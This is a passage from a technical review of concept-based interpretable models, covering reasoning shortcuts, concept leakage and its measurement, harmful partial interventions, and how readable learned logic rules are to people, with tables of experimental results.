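| Variant with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
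| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Self-explainable network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On the sum task, which has no shortcuts, most models recovered both the digits and the rule. On the parity task, which here included even-odd pairs in training, the models predicted the answers about as well but the concepts less well. Even DeepProbLog, with the correct rule, scored only 0.43 on the concepts.

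The researchers also measured concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that the encoder never uses. Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant both had a collapse of 0.80, so they used two of the ten digit values. These models had almost certainly learned parity, because an encoder that outputs one digit for every even number and another for every odd number would have the same collapse and the same concept score of 0.07. Two of the ten digits would have an F1 of one third and the other eight an F1 of zero, which average to 0.07.

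The low rule scores are harder to interpret. A truth table that received only two of the ten digits in training has arbitrary entries for the other eight, which explains a score near chance. But the score also depends on the matching, and if the encoder merges digits, no sensible matching exists. Even a correct rule can then score badly because it receives the wrong digits.

On Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, three models scored 0.99 on the answers but between 0.19 and 0.25 on the concepts. Two of these models also learned a rule, and both scored 0.01 on that rule.

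BDD-OIA is closer to practice, with almost 16,000 training images from driving videos, 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on the actions and 0.44 on the concepts, and the concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 and 0.43. Bortolotti and colleagues see the same trend here, but this is weaker evidence for shortcuts because the models were also far from perfect on the actions. Some of the wrong concepts may come from ordinary errors in recognising what is on the road.

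### What the remedies achieved

According to Marconato and colleagues, four factors determine whether a model can learn a shortcut: the rule, the cases the training data cover, the functions the networks can represent, and the training objective. Each remedy changes at least one of them.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested two kinds of additional labels for a concept bottleneck model on the parity task without even-odd training pairs. Concept labels give the true digit for each image. Rule examples pair true digits with the correct answer to train the task predictor without images.

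| Additional labels | Answers on familiar kinds of pairs | Answers on even-odd pairs | Rule on even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The first row shows the subtraction example in practice, where the model is almost perfect on familiar pairs but gets nearly all the new ones wrong. Rule examples alone did not help, because the encoder can still output parity when the rule is correct.

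The third row shows that accurate concepts do not guarantee the right rule. The model learned to read digits, but no training image showed an even digit before an odd one, so training never determined the weights for those combinations. Correlated concepts cause the same problem. If every red fruit in the training data is also round, a rule can use "red" or "round" and be equally accurate, even if only one of them matters. Even a perfect encoder cannot determine which concept belongs in the rule, but adding a few red fruits that are not round to the training data could.

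With both kinds of labels, the model also answered correctly on the new pairs, probably because the rule examples covered the even-odd combinations missing from the images. The rule score was 0.69 but varied widely between runs, with a deviation of 0.27.

Training on several tasks with the same concepts can also help. A model that has to predict both the parity and the sum can no longer merge 3 and 7. In theory, solving several tasks perfectly is the same as solving one task with all their rules combined. But even unlimited tasks only force the encoder to give each combination of true concepts its own code. The encoder could still mix two concepts within that code, unless it processes the objects separately. Suitable extra tasks may also be hard to find.

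All these experiments processed each digit or object separately. The same encoder read each digit, and in Clevr an object detector first cut out the objects. This prevents the encoder from putting information about one object into the concepts of another, but the parity results show that it is not enough to prevent reasoning shortcuts.

The researchers also tried three remedies that need no labels:

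- Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and some information about style.
- Entropy maximisation rewards the encoder for using all concept values about equally often.
- Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar concept predictions for altered copies of the same image and different ones for other images.

None of them improved the concepts or the rule on the parity task, even in combination. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, but an encoder can use all ten values and still mix up the digits. The self-explainable network had a collapse of only 0.01 and a concept score of 0.49. Of everything tested on this task, only concept labels improved all the measures, and the improvement grew with the number of digits that had labels.

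### One labelled image per concept

Labelling every training image is expensive, so some newer methods use a few labelled images as reference points, called prototypes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) showed that prototypes greatly reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts if the encoder places images of the same concept close together. The method still needed a training objective designed for each task.

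Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) remove that step in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Their method, Soft-PNet, starts with one labelled image of each digit and some altered copies of it. The encoder turns these images into vectors, and the average of the vectors is the digit's prototype. The method then gives a new image a probability for each digit based on how close the image's vector is to each prototype. It also needs the correct rule, which it uses to list the concept combinations that fit an answer.

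Suppose two images show a 3 and a 7, and the only label is their sum, 10. Nine pairs of digits have this sum, including (3, 7) and (8, 2). For the first image, the encoder gives a probability of 0.4 to 3 and 0.5 to 8. For the second, it gives 0.6 to 7 and 0.1 to 2. The pair (3, 7) then scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and (8, 2) scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If we consider only these two pairs, their shares are 0.83 and 0.17. Training therefore raises the probability that the first image is a 3, although the encoder initially gave 8 a higher probability.

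The comparison below gives the share of digits that each method recognised correctly. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the label is the sum of two digits. The two digits are both even or both odd in training, while each test pair has one even and one odd digit. In Visual Sudoku, the label indicates whether a 4 × 4 board is valid.

| Method | MNIST-EvenOdd | Visual Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Search among fitting combinations, no prototypes | 27% | 32% |
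| Soft-PNet | 96% | 99% |

The earlier prototype method did about as well as Soft-PNet, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the labelled images. Soft-PNet's advantages are that it uses the same objective for every task and takes up to 50% less time per pass through the data.

Both results depend on having the right rule from the start, so they do not show that prototypes prevent joint shortcuts. Handwritten digits also suit the method because most 3s look alike. A single photograph of a hooked bill would be a poor reference for all birds with hooked bills.

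### Stored images that show what a concept means

Concept labels can be wrong, and even when a label is correct, an encoder can learn to predict it from the image background. The Prototype-Grounded Concept Model by Colamonaco and colleagues, which stores image parts as prototypes, is meant to make such problems visible. It needs concept labels for training, unlike Soft-PNet, and it learns many prototypes instead of receiving one per concept.

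The model cuts an image into parts, such as the hair and nose of a face, and hides everything else. For each part, it averages the concept lists of the stored prototypes, weighted by similarity.

To make the stored pictures trustworthy, the model replaces each learned prototype, halfway through training, with the most similar real image part from the training data. It also computes the prototype's vector from this picture, so the vector cannot contain information that the picture lacks.

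This reduced accuracy only slightly. The table compares the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model and the Memory Reasoner. Concept accuracy weights true and false cases equally.

| Model | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: answers | CUB: concepts | CUB: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 63.6% |
| Memory Reasoner | 76.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 63.0% |
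| Prototype-Grounded Concept Model | 78.5% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 63.4% |

In the test with faulty labels, the researchers relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. A stored picture of a 3 with the concept "digit 1" is easy to spot. Deleting such prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, slightly less than correcting their lists did.

Checking is harder on real photographs. The bird model stores 350 prototypes with 112 concepts each, so a person would have to review 39,200 entries. Each prototype is also a whole photograph, so it does not show which part of the bird stands for "hooked bill".

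Even a clear picture of a prototype leaves some doubt about what the model will match to it, because a neural network computes the similarity. Suppose a prototype shows a red apple and lists "red" and "round". If the network compares mainly shapes, it will match a green apple to the prototype, and the model will predict "red". To notice this error, a person has to see both the prototype and the images the model matches to it.

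### Detecting a shortcut

A readable rule helps people find some shortcuts. Someone who knows that two concepts stand for "the first digit is odd" and "the second digit is odd" can see that "first and not second" leaves out pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit. But a reader cannot tell from a driving rule that its "red light" concept also stands for "pedestrian", because the rule as written matches traffic law.

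Reasoning shortcuts matter most for models that learn rules without concept labels. A person has to name the concepts these models learn, and a plausible name may make an arbitrary rule look sensible. A correct rule can safely replace labels only if it distinguishes the concepts from one another. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner needed few labels when it had the rules for MNIST addition, but with a parity rule its encoder could have merged digits.

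The encoder's confidence is also an unreliable sign that its concepts are correct. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that models which predict each concept independently can rarely express uncertainty between competing shortcuts. Suppose an encoder cannot tell whether an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian or a red light. If it independently gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.25, so the model predicts "stop" with a probability of only 0.75. Training therefore pushes the encoder to become certain of at least one of them, even if it picks the wrong one.

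Some checks need no concept labels. Before training, a designer can check whether any training answer depends on the difference between two values of a concept. After training, the designer can count how many values the encoder uses. With a few labelled inputs, the designer can also compare concept accuracy with answer accuracy, the main diagnostic that Galván-López and colleagues use. A large gap suggests a shortcut, but a small gap does not show that the rule is correct. The rule needs a separate test on correct concept values, especially in combinations that were absent from training.

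Testing the parity model on ten labelled images, one of each digit, would be enough to show that its encoder maps all five odd digits to the same number.

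## Information in concept predictions beyond what their names say

Leakage, the extra information in a concept prediction, can occur even when the encoder predicts the concept correctly for every bird. Suppose all birds of two species have red wings, and the encoder scores "red wing" at 0.81 for one species and 0.87 for the other. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but a task predictor with a threshold at 0.84 can still use the score to tell the species apart. Leakage can also make a correct human intervention cause errors. If a person confirms the red wing by setting the score to 1, the score is above the threshold for both species, and the predictor classifies every bird as the second species.

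A threshold at 0.5 turns both scores into 1 and removes the difference. Hard concepts can still leak information because the encoder's mistakes may depend on the species. For example, the wings may often be folded, so that only some photographs show the red.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show a red wing | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Photographs where the encoder predicts one | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

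If the encoder predicts red wings in 20 photographs of species A that lack them, and misses them in 20 photographs of species B that have them, it is correct on 80% of the photographs. Guessing the species from the true concept would be right 60% of the time, but guessing from the encoder's yes or no would be right 80% of the time. With 112 concepts, many small tendencies of this kind can together identify the species.

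### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information I(c, y) is the number of bits of that uncertainty that disappear once c is known. For a concept with true value cᵢ and prediction ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

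CTLᵢ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ, y) / H(y) ).

In the table above, the true concept gives 0.03 bits of information about the species and the prediction gives 0.28, so the leakage is 0.25 bits. With the scores of 0.81 and 0.87, the true concept gives 0 bits and the prediction gives the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum.

Predictions can also carry information about other concepts. The interconcept leakage of concepts i and j is

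ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) · H(cⱼ)) ).

For example, it is above zero if the score for "red wing" rises whenever the bird has a long tail, even though the two properties are unrelated in the labels.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what all the predictions together reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

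I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts. For the table above, the result is 0.32 bits. This measure can detect information that no single concept contains, as when the exclusive-or of two scores gives the answer. However, it has had little testing outside artificial data, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

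Parisini and colleagues say that hard models, which they define as models whose encoder is trained without the answers and passes on only 0 or 1, cannot leak. Makonnen and colleagues disagree, citing earlier experiments in which hard concepts did leak, though less than soft ones. Training without the answers removes one cause of leakage, but the encoder's mistakes can still correlate with the species.

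Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and both got every concept and every answer right. The models differed only in the weight placed on concept errors in training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced all predicted concepts with the true values, the first model stayed perfect, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score.

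Both new measures can miss extra information on the usual version of CUB. Its concept labels are the same for every image of a species and identify that species, so H(y | c) is zero and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero for every model. Concepts-task leakage can still detect extra information in soft scores, but it detects almost none in hard ones, because the label it compares them with depends only on the species.

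### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used their measures to test four suspected causes.

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Leakage fell as they raised the weight of concept errors, but it never reached zero. At weights above about 10, the models learned the task poorly or leaked more again.
- **Too much room in the representation.** Models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than models that passed on scores between 0 and 1, even at high concept weights.
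- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **Too simple a task predictor.** When the answer was not a linear function of the concepts, models with a linear task predictor leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last result is a problem for anyone who wants short, readable rules. If the task requires exclusive-or and the predictor cannot compute it, joint training can cause the encoder to put the exclusive-or into the concept scores. The predictor then looks simple because the encoder computes the exclusive-or.

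*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of missing concepts. The task is to recognise ten kinds of clothing from eight broad categories, and the category "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true categories allow an accuracy of only 60%, but an ordinary soft model reached 91%. As the researchers corrected its concept predictions, its accuracy fell to 60%.

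They then restricted which concepts each answer could use, so that "T-shirt" depended only on "tops". Accuracy dropped to 57% and the excess disappeared, even though the concepts were still soft. The ordinary model had apparently encoded much of its information about shirts in unrelated concepts.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined the labels as well as the models in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). CUB's original annotators recorded what they saw in each photograph, and their records match the species-wide labels for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. An encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test. Published models score about 95%, which they can only do by predicting properties that are typical of the species but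 not visible in the photograph.

The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the species using only the annotators' labels. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, while common concept models exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference rather than an upper limit, because only one crowd worker labelled each photograph and because a score can express how red something is, which a yes-or-no label cannot.

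They name four design choices that can let information about the species into the concept scores:

- **A wide view.** Each score can depend on the whole photograph, so the encoder can predict "red wing" from the head or the background.
- **Shared features.** All concepts use the same internal vector, which encourages the network to store whatever helps with many of them at once.
- **Scores that depend on vector length.** A score is usually the product of two vectors, w · g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ. A longer feature vector g can push up many scores together without matching any one concept better.
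- **Training on the answer.** In joint training, errors in the species also change the concept scores.

To measure the effect, they froze each trained encoder and fitted a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. All the encoders below learned from species-wide labels and compared vectors only by direction, not length. "Separate" means each concept had its own features.

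| View | Features | Trained on answers | Concepts right | Species from scores | Species from hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | separate | no | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Wide | shared | no | 82.5% | 64.7% | 60.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | no | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | yes | 70.6% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | separate | no | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
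| 9 × 9 pixels | separate | no | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

Narrowing the view to small patches had the largest effect, lowering the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information came from beyond the local patch. But part of the drop must come from less accurate concept predictions. Concept accuracy fell by five points, and because the species-wide labels identify the species perfectly, an encoder that reproduces them less accurately also reveals less about the species.

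The effect of training on the answer is harder to dismiss, since the probe improved by 12 points while the concept predictions got 20 points worse. The evidence on the other two choices is weaker, because shared features lowered the probe's accuracy instead of raising it and the table does not vary the use of vector length. In a separate test on a standard model, removing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

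The last column shows that thresholding the scores has little effect here. The whole pattern of yes and no answers identifies the species, so the fine differences between scores hardly matter. The same was true of two existing designs, except when they learned from the labels for individual photographs.

| Model and labels | Its own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
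| Concept bottleneck model, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With photograph labels, thresholding the concept embedding model's scores lowered the probe's accuracy by 13 points, to near the 37.5% reference. A probe on the model's concept embeddings reached 68.6%, so the embeddings contained information that the scores lacked.

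The researchers then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. If the model bases its "yellow belly" score on the belly, blurring the belly should lower that score. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, with little change in the concept scores to alert a user.

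Blurring lowered the concept scores of the model with 33 × 33 patches by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the model often relied on the wrong part of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. The patch with the highest score was near the right part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. After training on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. When all birds of a species share their labels, the head predicts every label well, including those for the belly and wings.

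### Whether leakage matters

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a model's explanations false and makes it unsafe to correct the model's concept scores. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not cover, so the model may encode the spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then erases or changes the hidden information. The researchers advise designers to check first whether any classifier can predict the answer from the true concepts. If none can, and nobody can supply more concepts, they consider the data unsuitable for a concept-based model.

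Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that this advice would rule out most real tasks, because concept sets are usually incomplete. With an incomplete set, a model without leakage is less accurate and still cannot fully explain the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also calls the charge that leakage makes models uninterpretable ill-posed, since critics rarely say which measurable property is lost, but accepts that leakage can severely damage interventions when new data differ from the training data.

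Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers what the answer needs and the concepts lack, such as the crown that separates a pomegranate from an apple. Localisation means that what a concept says about the answer sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes. If C stands for the true concepts, X for the input, Y for the answer and R for the extra information, sufficiency is

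I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

To encourage both, the paper adds a training loss term for the error in the answer when all concepts have their correct values. The main experiment used 22 of the CUB concepts, and one model also had 500 unnamed values, which makes leakage easy.

| | Model with 500 unnamed values | Model without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ROC AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

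The leaky model also improved when the researchers corrected its concepts, and it stayed ahead of the model without leakage throughout. Without the added term, several leaky designs barely responded to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' linear task predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as in two training runs of the model without leakage (4.45). Without the added term, an average of 2.01 were the same.

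These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. They provide less evidence about explanations. Together, the 500 unnamed values can outweigh five large weights, and the extra 26 points of accuracy are unlikely to come from the 22 concepts. When two species have the same 22 properties, the concepts cannot explain why the model chose one over the other.

The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves. Parisini and colleagues also found that leaky concept embedding models can respond well to corrections. They treat a bad response as proof of leakage, but don't take a good response to mean there is none. One reason is an effect they call alignment leakage. Training with random corrections can teach the network to put more information about the answer into whichever of a concept's two vectors is correct. A correction then helps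 partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. They found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

### Corrections that do harm along the way

Researchers from both sides, including Espinosa Zarlenga, contributed to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026). The paper proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

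For example, suppose a fruit is sellable exactly when it is ripe. The encoder gets "ripe" wrong for 10% of ripe fruit and 10% of unripe fruit, and an unnamed value records each mistake. The task predictor reverses "ripe" whenever the value indicates a mistake, so every answer is right. If a person corrects "ripe", the value still indicates a mistake, so the predictor reverses the corrected label and gives the wrong answer. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions are not enough without a suitable task predictor, and the added training term would penalise this predictor.

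That term covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice people correct a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models with unnamed extra values on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

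They add a further penalty for any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The share is still high partly because an order counts as harmful after even a tiny increase at one of its 50 steps. The increases are small compared with the result for models without either penalty, which ended up worse by 0.0198 after all 50 corrections. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left out more of the information needed for the task.

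Correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction wrong even without leakage. Suppose a model with hard concepts uses the rule "red and not soft" for sellable fruit, and a fruit is both red and soft. If the encoder fails to detect either property, the rule still gives the right answer, "no". Correcting only "red" changes the answer to a wrong "yes", and correcting "soft" as well changes it back. A reader of the rule can see why this happens and which concept to check next.

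### Information penalties and separate channels

Another approach is to limit how much information the concept layer can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on the mutual information between the input X and the concepts C. With Z for the network's internal representation, training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results on CUB for one of the paper's two versions of the penalty. A lower impurity score is meant to indicate less leakage.

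| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Impurity before | Impurity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts, joint training | 70.8% | 72.7% | 4.69 | 2.01 |
| Hard concepts, independent training | 64.4% | 68.9% | 3.77 | 3.58 |
| Concept embeddings trained for corrections | 75.9% | 77.8% | 8.74 | 6.15 |

The soft model's average accuracy over a series of corrections rose from 54% to 66%. On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, its accuracy without corrections rose from 79.7% to 85.0%. On animal photographs, however, the penalty made little difference to most models.

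The penalty evidently improved accuracy, but the evidence that it reduced leakage is weaker, so it may not have helped by making the concepts purer. The impurity figures are Oracle Impurity Scores, which Parisini and colleagues found to be well above zero for hard models and to vary widely across repeated measurements. In the table, the penalised soft model has a better impurity score than the independently trained hard model, which should leak least. The objective also rewards information about the answer in the concepts, and concepts-task leakage is an excess of that information. The paper's own estimates show that ordinary soft models kept less information about the input than the penalised ones.

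A model can also carry the missing information in a separate channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues added one to their clothing model and switched it off at random during training, so that the model would use the concepts where it could. Accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The channel's output varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts cannot separate, but hardly at all for trousers, which the concepts can separate from other clothes. Users can therefore see for which answers the concepts are not enough, though not how the model recognises a shirt.

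### What a threshold protects in a rule

Hard concepts solve part of the problem for models that evaluate logic rules. Suppose a rule requires four properties, and two birds have all four. The encoder scores each property at 0.81 for the first bird and 0.87 for the second. With soft concepts and product logic, the rule's value is 0.81⁴, or 0.43, for the first bird and 0.87⁴, or 0.57, for the second. The model predicts "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, though both have every property the rule requires. If the concept scores are first thresholded at 0.5, all eight become 1 and the rule is true for both birds. Any remaining difference between the predictions must come from elsewhere, such as a rule selector that receives the image.

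As a further safeguard, the Memory Reasoner evaluates its rules on the true concept values during training. Errors in the answer therefore do not pass through the rules into the concept predictions, and a simple rule cannot cause the encoder to do the difficult part. The model that feeds soft concepts through logic gates has neither safeguard. Its best version on CUB gave concept errors so little weight that Parisini and colleagues' results would suggest high leakage.

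Neither safeguard determines which parts of an image the encoder uses. If the encoder learned from species-wide labels, it may predict all three concepts in the rule "yellow belly and grey wings and long tail" from the shape and colour of the bird's head. The concepts then appear to the reader as three separate observations that support one another, but each one only indicates that the bird looks like species A. The whole rule then fails when a leaf covers the head, even if the belly, wings and tail are in plain view.

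This differs from a reasoning shortcut, because "yellow belly" may be true of nearly every bird for which the model predicts it. The problem appears in unusual cases, such as a young bird whose belly is not yet yellow. The model can still predict a yellow belly, and the rule can still be true. If a birdwatcher corrects the concept, the rule becomes false, and the accurate correction may cause the model to reject the right species.

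## Whether people can follow and use the rules

Someone who understands a model's rule should be able to predict the model's next answer. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean this ability, so a system can be interpretable to one user and not to another. In one of their examples, Donald Duck can tell that his car won't start because the tank is empty, but he needs a mechanic to find an oil leak.

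### Translating and inferring

In another example, Donald has a thermostat without a manual. Its wheel has eight positions, and its display runs from 0 to 10. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1 and he is too hot. He guesses that a higher wheel position means more heat and a lower number on the display means a warmer room. He expects to be comfortable at position 4, and he is. Donald has learned to translate the thermostat's settings into his own terms, such as "high heat", and can reason in those terms.

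Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, state this as an equation. If m is the model, h the user's own reasoning and τ the translation from the model's terms into the user's, the model is fully interpretable to that user when

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

On the left, the model computes its answer and the user translates it, while on the right, the user translates the input and works out the answer alone. Suppose the apple model receives (1, 1, 0) and outputs 1, which the user translates as "apple". The user can also translate (1, 1, 0) as "red, round and not soft", apply the rule, and get the same answer. If the two methods give the same answer for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

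A user can pass this test even if the model's concepts have misleading names. If the model applied the concept "soft" to firm fruit, a user who had noticed this would still predict every answer correctly.

One can be certain that the two routes always agree only by comparing them on every possible input. Each yes/no concept doubles the number of cases, so three concepts give 8, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. A table for 10 × 10 binary pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the usual estimate for atoms is far larger, at 10⁸⁰.

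A concept bottleneck shortens the table because the user compares concepts instead of pixels. This works only if the input contains no information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. A Memory Reasoner does not meet this condition if its selector takes the image as input.

Splitting a rule into smaller steps shortens the table further. A function of 16 yes-or-no concepts has 65,536 cases. If the model first combines the concepts in four groups of four and then combines the four results, the user has five tables of 16 cases each, or 80 cases in total. This works only if a single yes or no can summarise each group. Models that define concepts through other concepts, such as the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, have this kind of structure.

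Knowing the form of the function helps even more. A user who knows that a fixed rule is a conjunction, and who has one input that the rule accepts, can find the rule by reversing one concept at a time. The answer changes exactly when the reversed concept belongs to the rule. For 112 concepts, this takes 112 trials instead of about 5 × 10³³.

### A meadowlark and an albatross

One of the formulas that Barbiero and colleagues extracted from their 2021 network identifies the western meadowlark by "yellow belly and buff legs and grey bill". The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the formula gives "yes" only when all three are true. A reader who knows that buff is a pale yellowish brown can apply it at a glance. But the reader's prediction of the network's output can still be wrong where the formula does not match the network.

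The rule for the Laysan albatross does compute the Memory Reasoner's answer, but it is much harder to follow. Debot and colleagues print nine positive concepts:

- white underparts, white breast, white belly and white throat;
- a solid breast, belly and back, meaning without a pattern;
- a black eye;
- a bill about as long as the head.

Of the 112 concepts, about 26 are irrelevant and about 77 are negative. The published bird rules omit the negative ones, so readers see nine of the full rule's roughly 86 conditions.

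One of the missing conditions is "not black wings". Suppose the encoder detects all nine printed features and also black wings. A reader who applies the printed rule predicts "yes", but the full rule is false, so the two routes in the equation disagree. Printing all 86 conditions would fix this but make the rule tedious to apply. A reader with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each condition would apply the meadowlark rule without a mistake 97% of the time and the full albatross rule 42% of the time.

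The number of conditions in a rule overstates its difficulty when people can group several conditions into one. People can hold about seven items in mind, according to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, but an item can be a group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a birdwatcher may read "white underparts, white breast and white belly" as a single feature, a white underside.

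### What makes a rule hard to read

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists common measures of a rule set's complexity: the number of attributes, the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the number of values an attribute can take, and the overlap between rules. Rules overlap when they apply to the same input. Overlapping rules with the same conclusion are only redundant in an ordinary rule set, but overlap matters more in the Memory Reasoner because the selector determines the prediction wherever only some of the rules are true.

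The list does not include negation, which can make even a short rule hard to picture. The 2021 formula for the horned lark has five conditions. One is a buff primary colour, and the other four rule out black under the tail, rounded wings, a solid back and striped wings.

A negated condition also leaves unclear which of several alternatives is true. One of the Memory Reasoner's rules for a positive restaurant review includes "food not bad", which is true if the food was good but also if the review never mentions it. The same rule contains "noise unknown", "noise not bad" and "noise not good". Each review has only one correct value for noise, so a person can read these three conditions as "noise unknown".

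Unfamiliar words make a rule harder to follow. Most people can judge whether a bird's throat is white, but fewer know where its nape ends and its crown begins. Replacing a technical word with a familiar one helps only if the new word applies to the same things as the concept the network learned.

### Experiments with people who read rules

Most controlled experiments on reading rules predate concept models with learned rules, and their results differ on which format is best. In a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from separate if-then rules than from a list where each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people judging credit applications did best with tables.

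Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, instead kept the format of the rules fixed and varied their complexity. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long breaks. The researchers invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses so that participants would not rely on what they already knew. A line of the rule set might be that an alien who is calm, or nodding on a sunny day, wants certain combinations of spices, vegetables and grains.

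Each participant answered three kinds of question:

- **Prediction:** what will the system recommend for this alien?
- **Verification:** does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- **Counterfactual:** would the verdict on the recommendation change if one fact about the alien changed?

The prediction questions resemble the forecasting test in the 2025 definition, and the counterfactual questions resemble a concept intervention. The table gives the estimated effects on response time and on difficulty, rated on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ranges cover the food and medical versions.

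| Change | Extra time for a correct answer | Change in rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds | 0.05 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds | 0.12 |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds | 0.18 to 0.25 |
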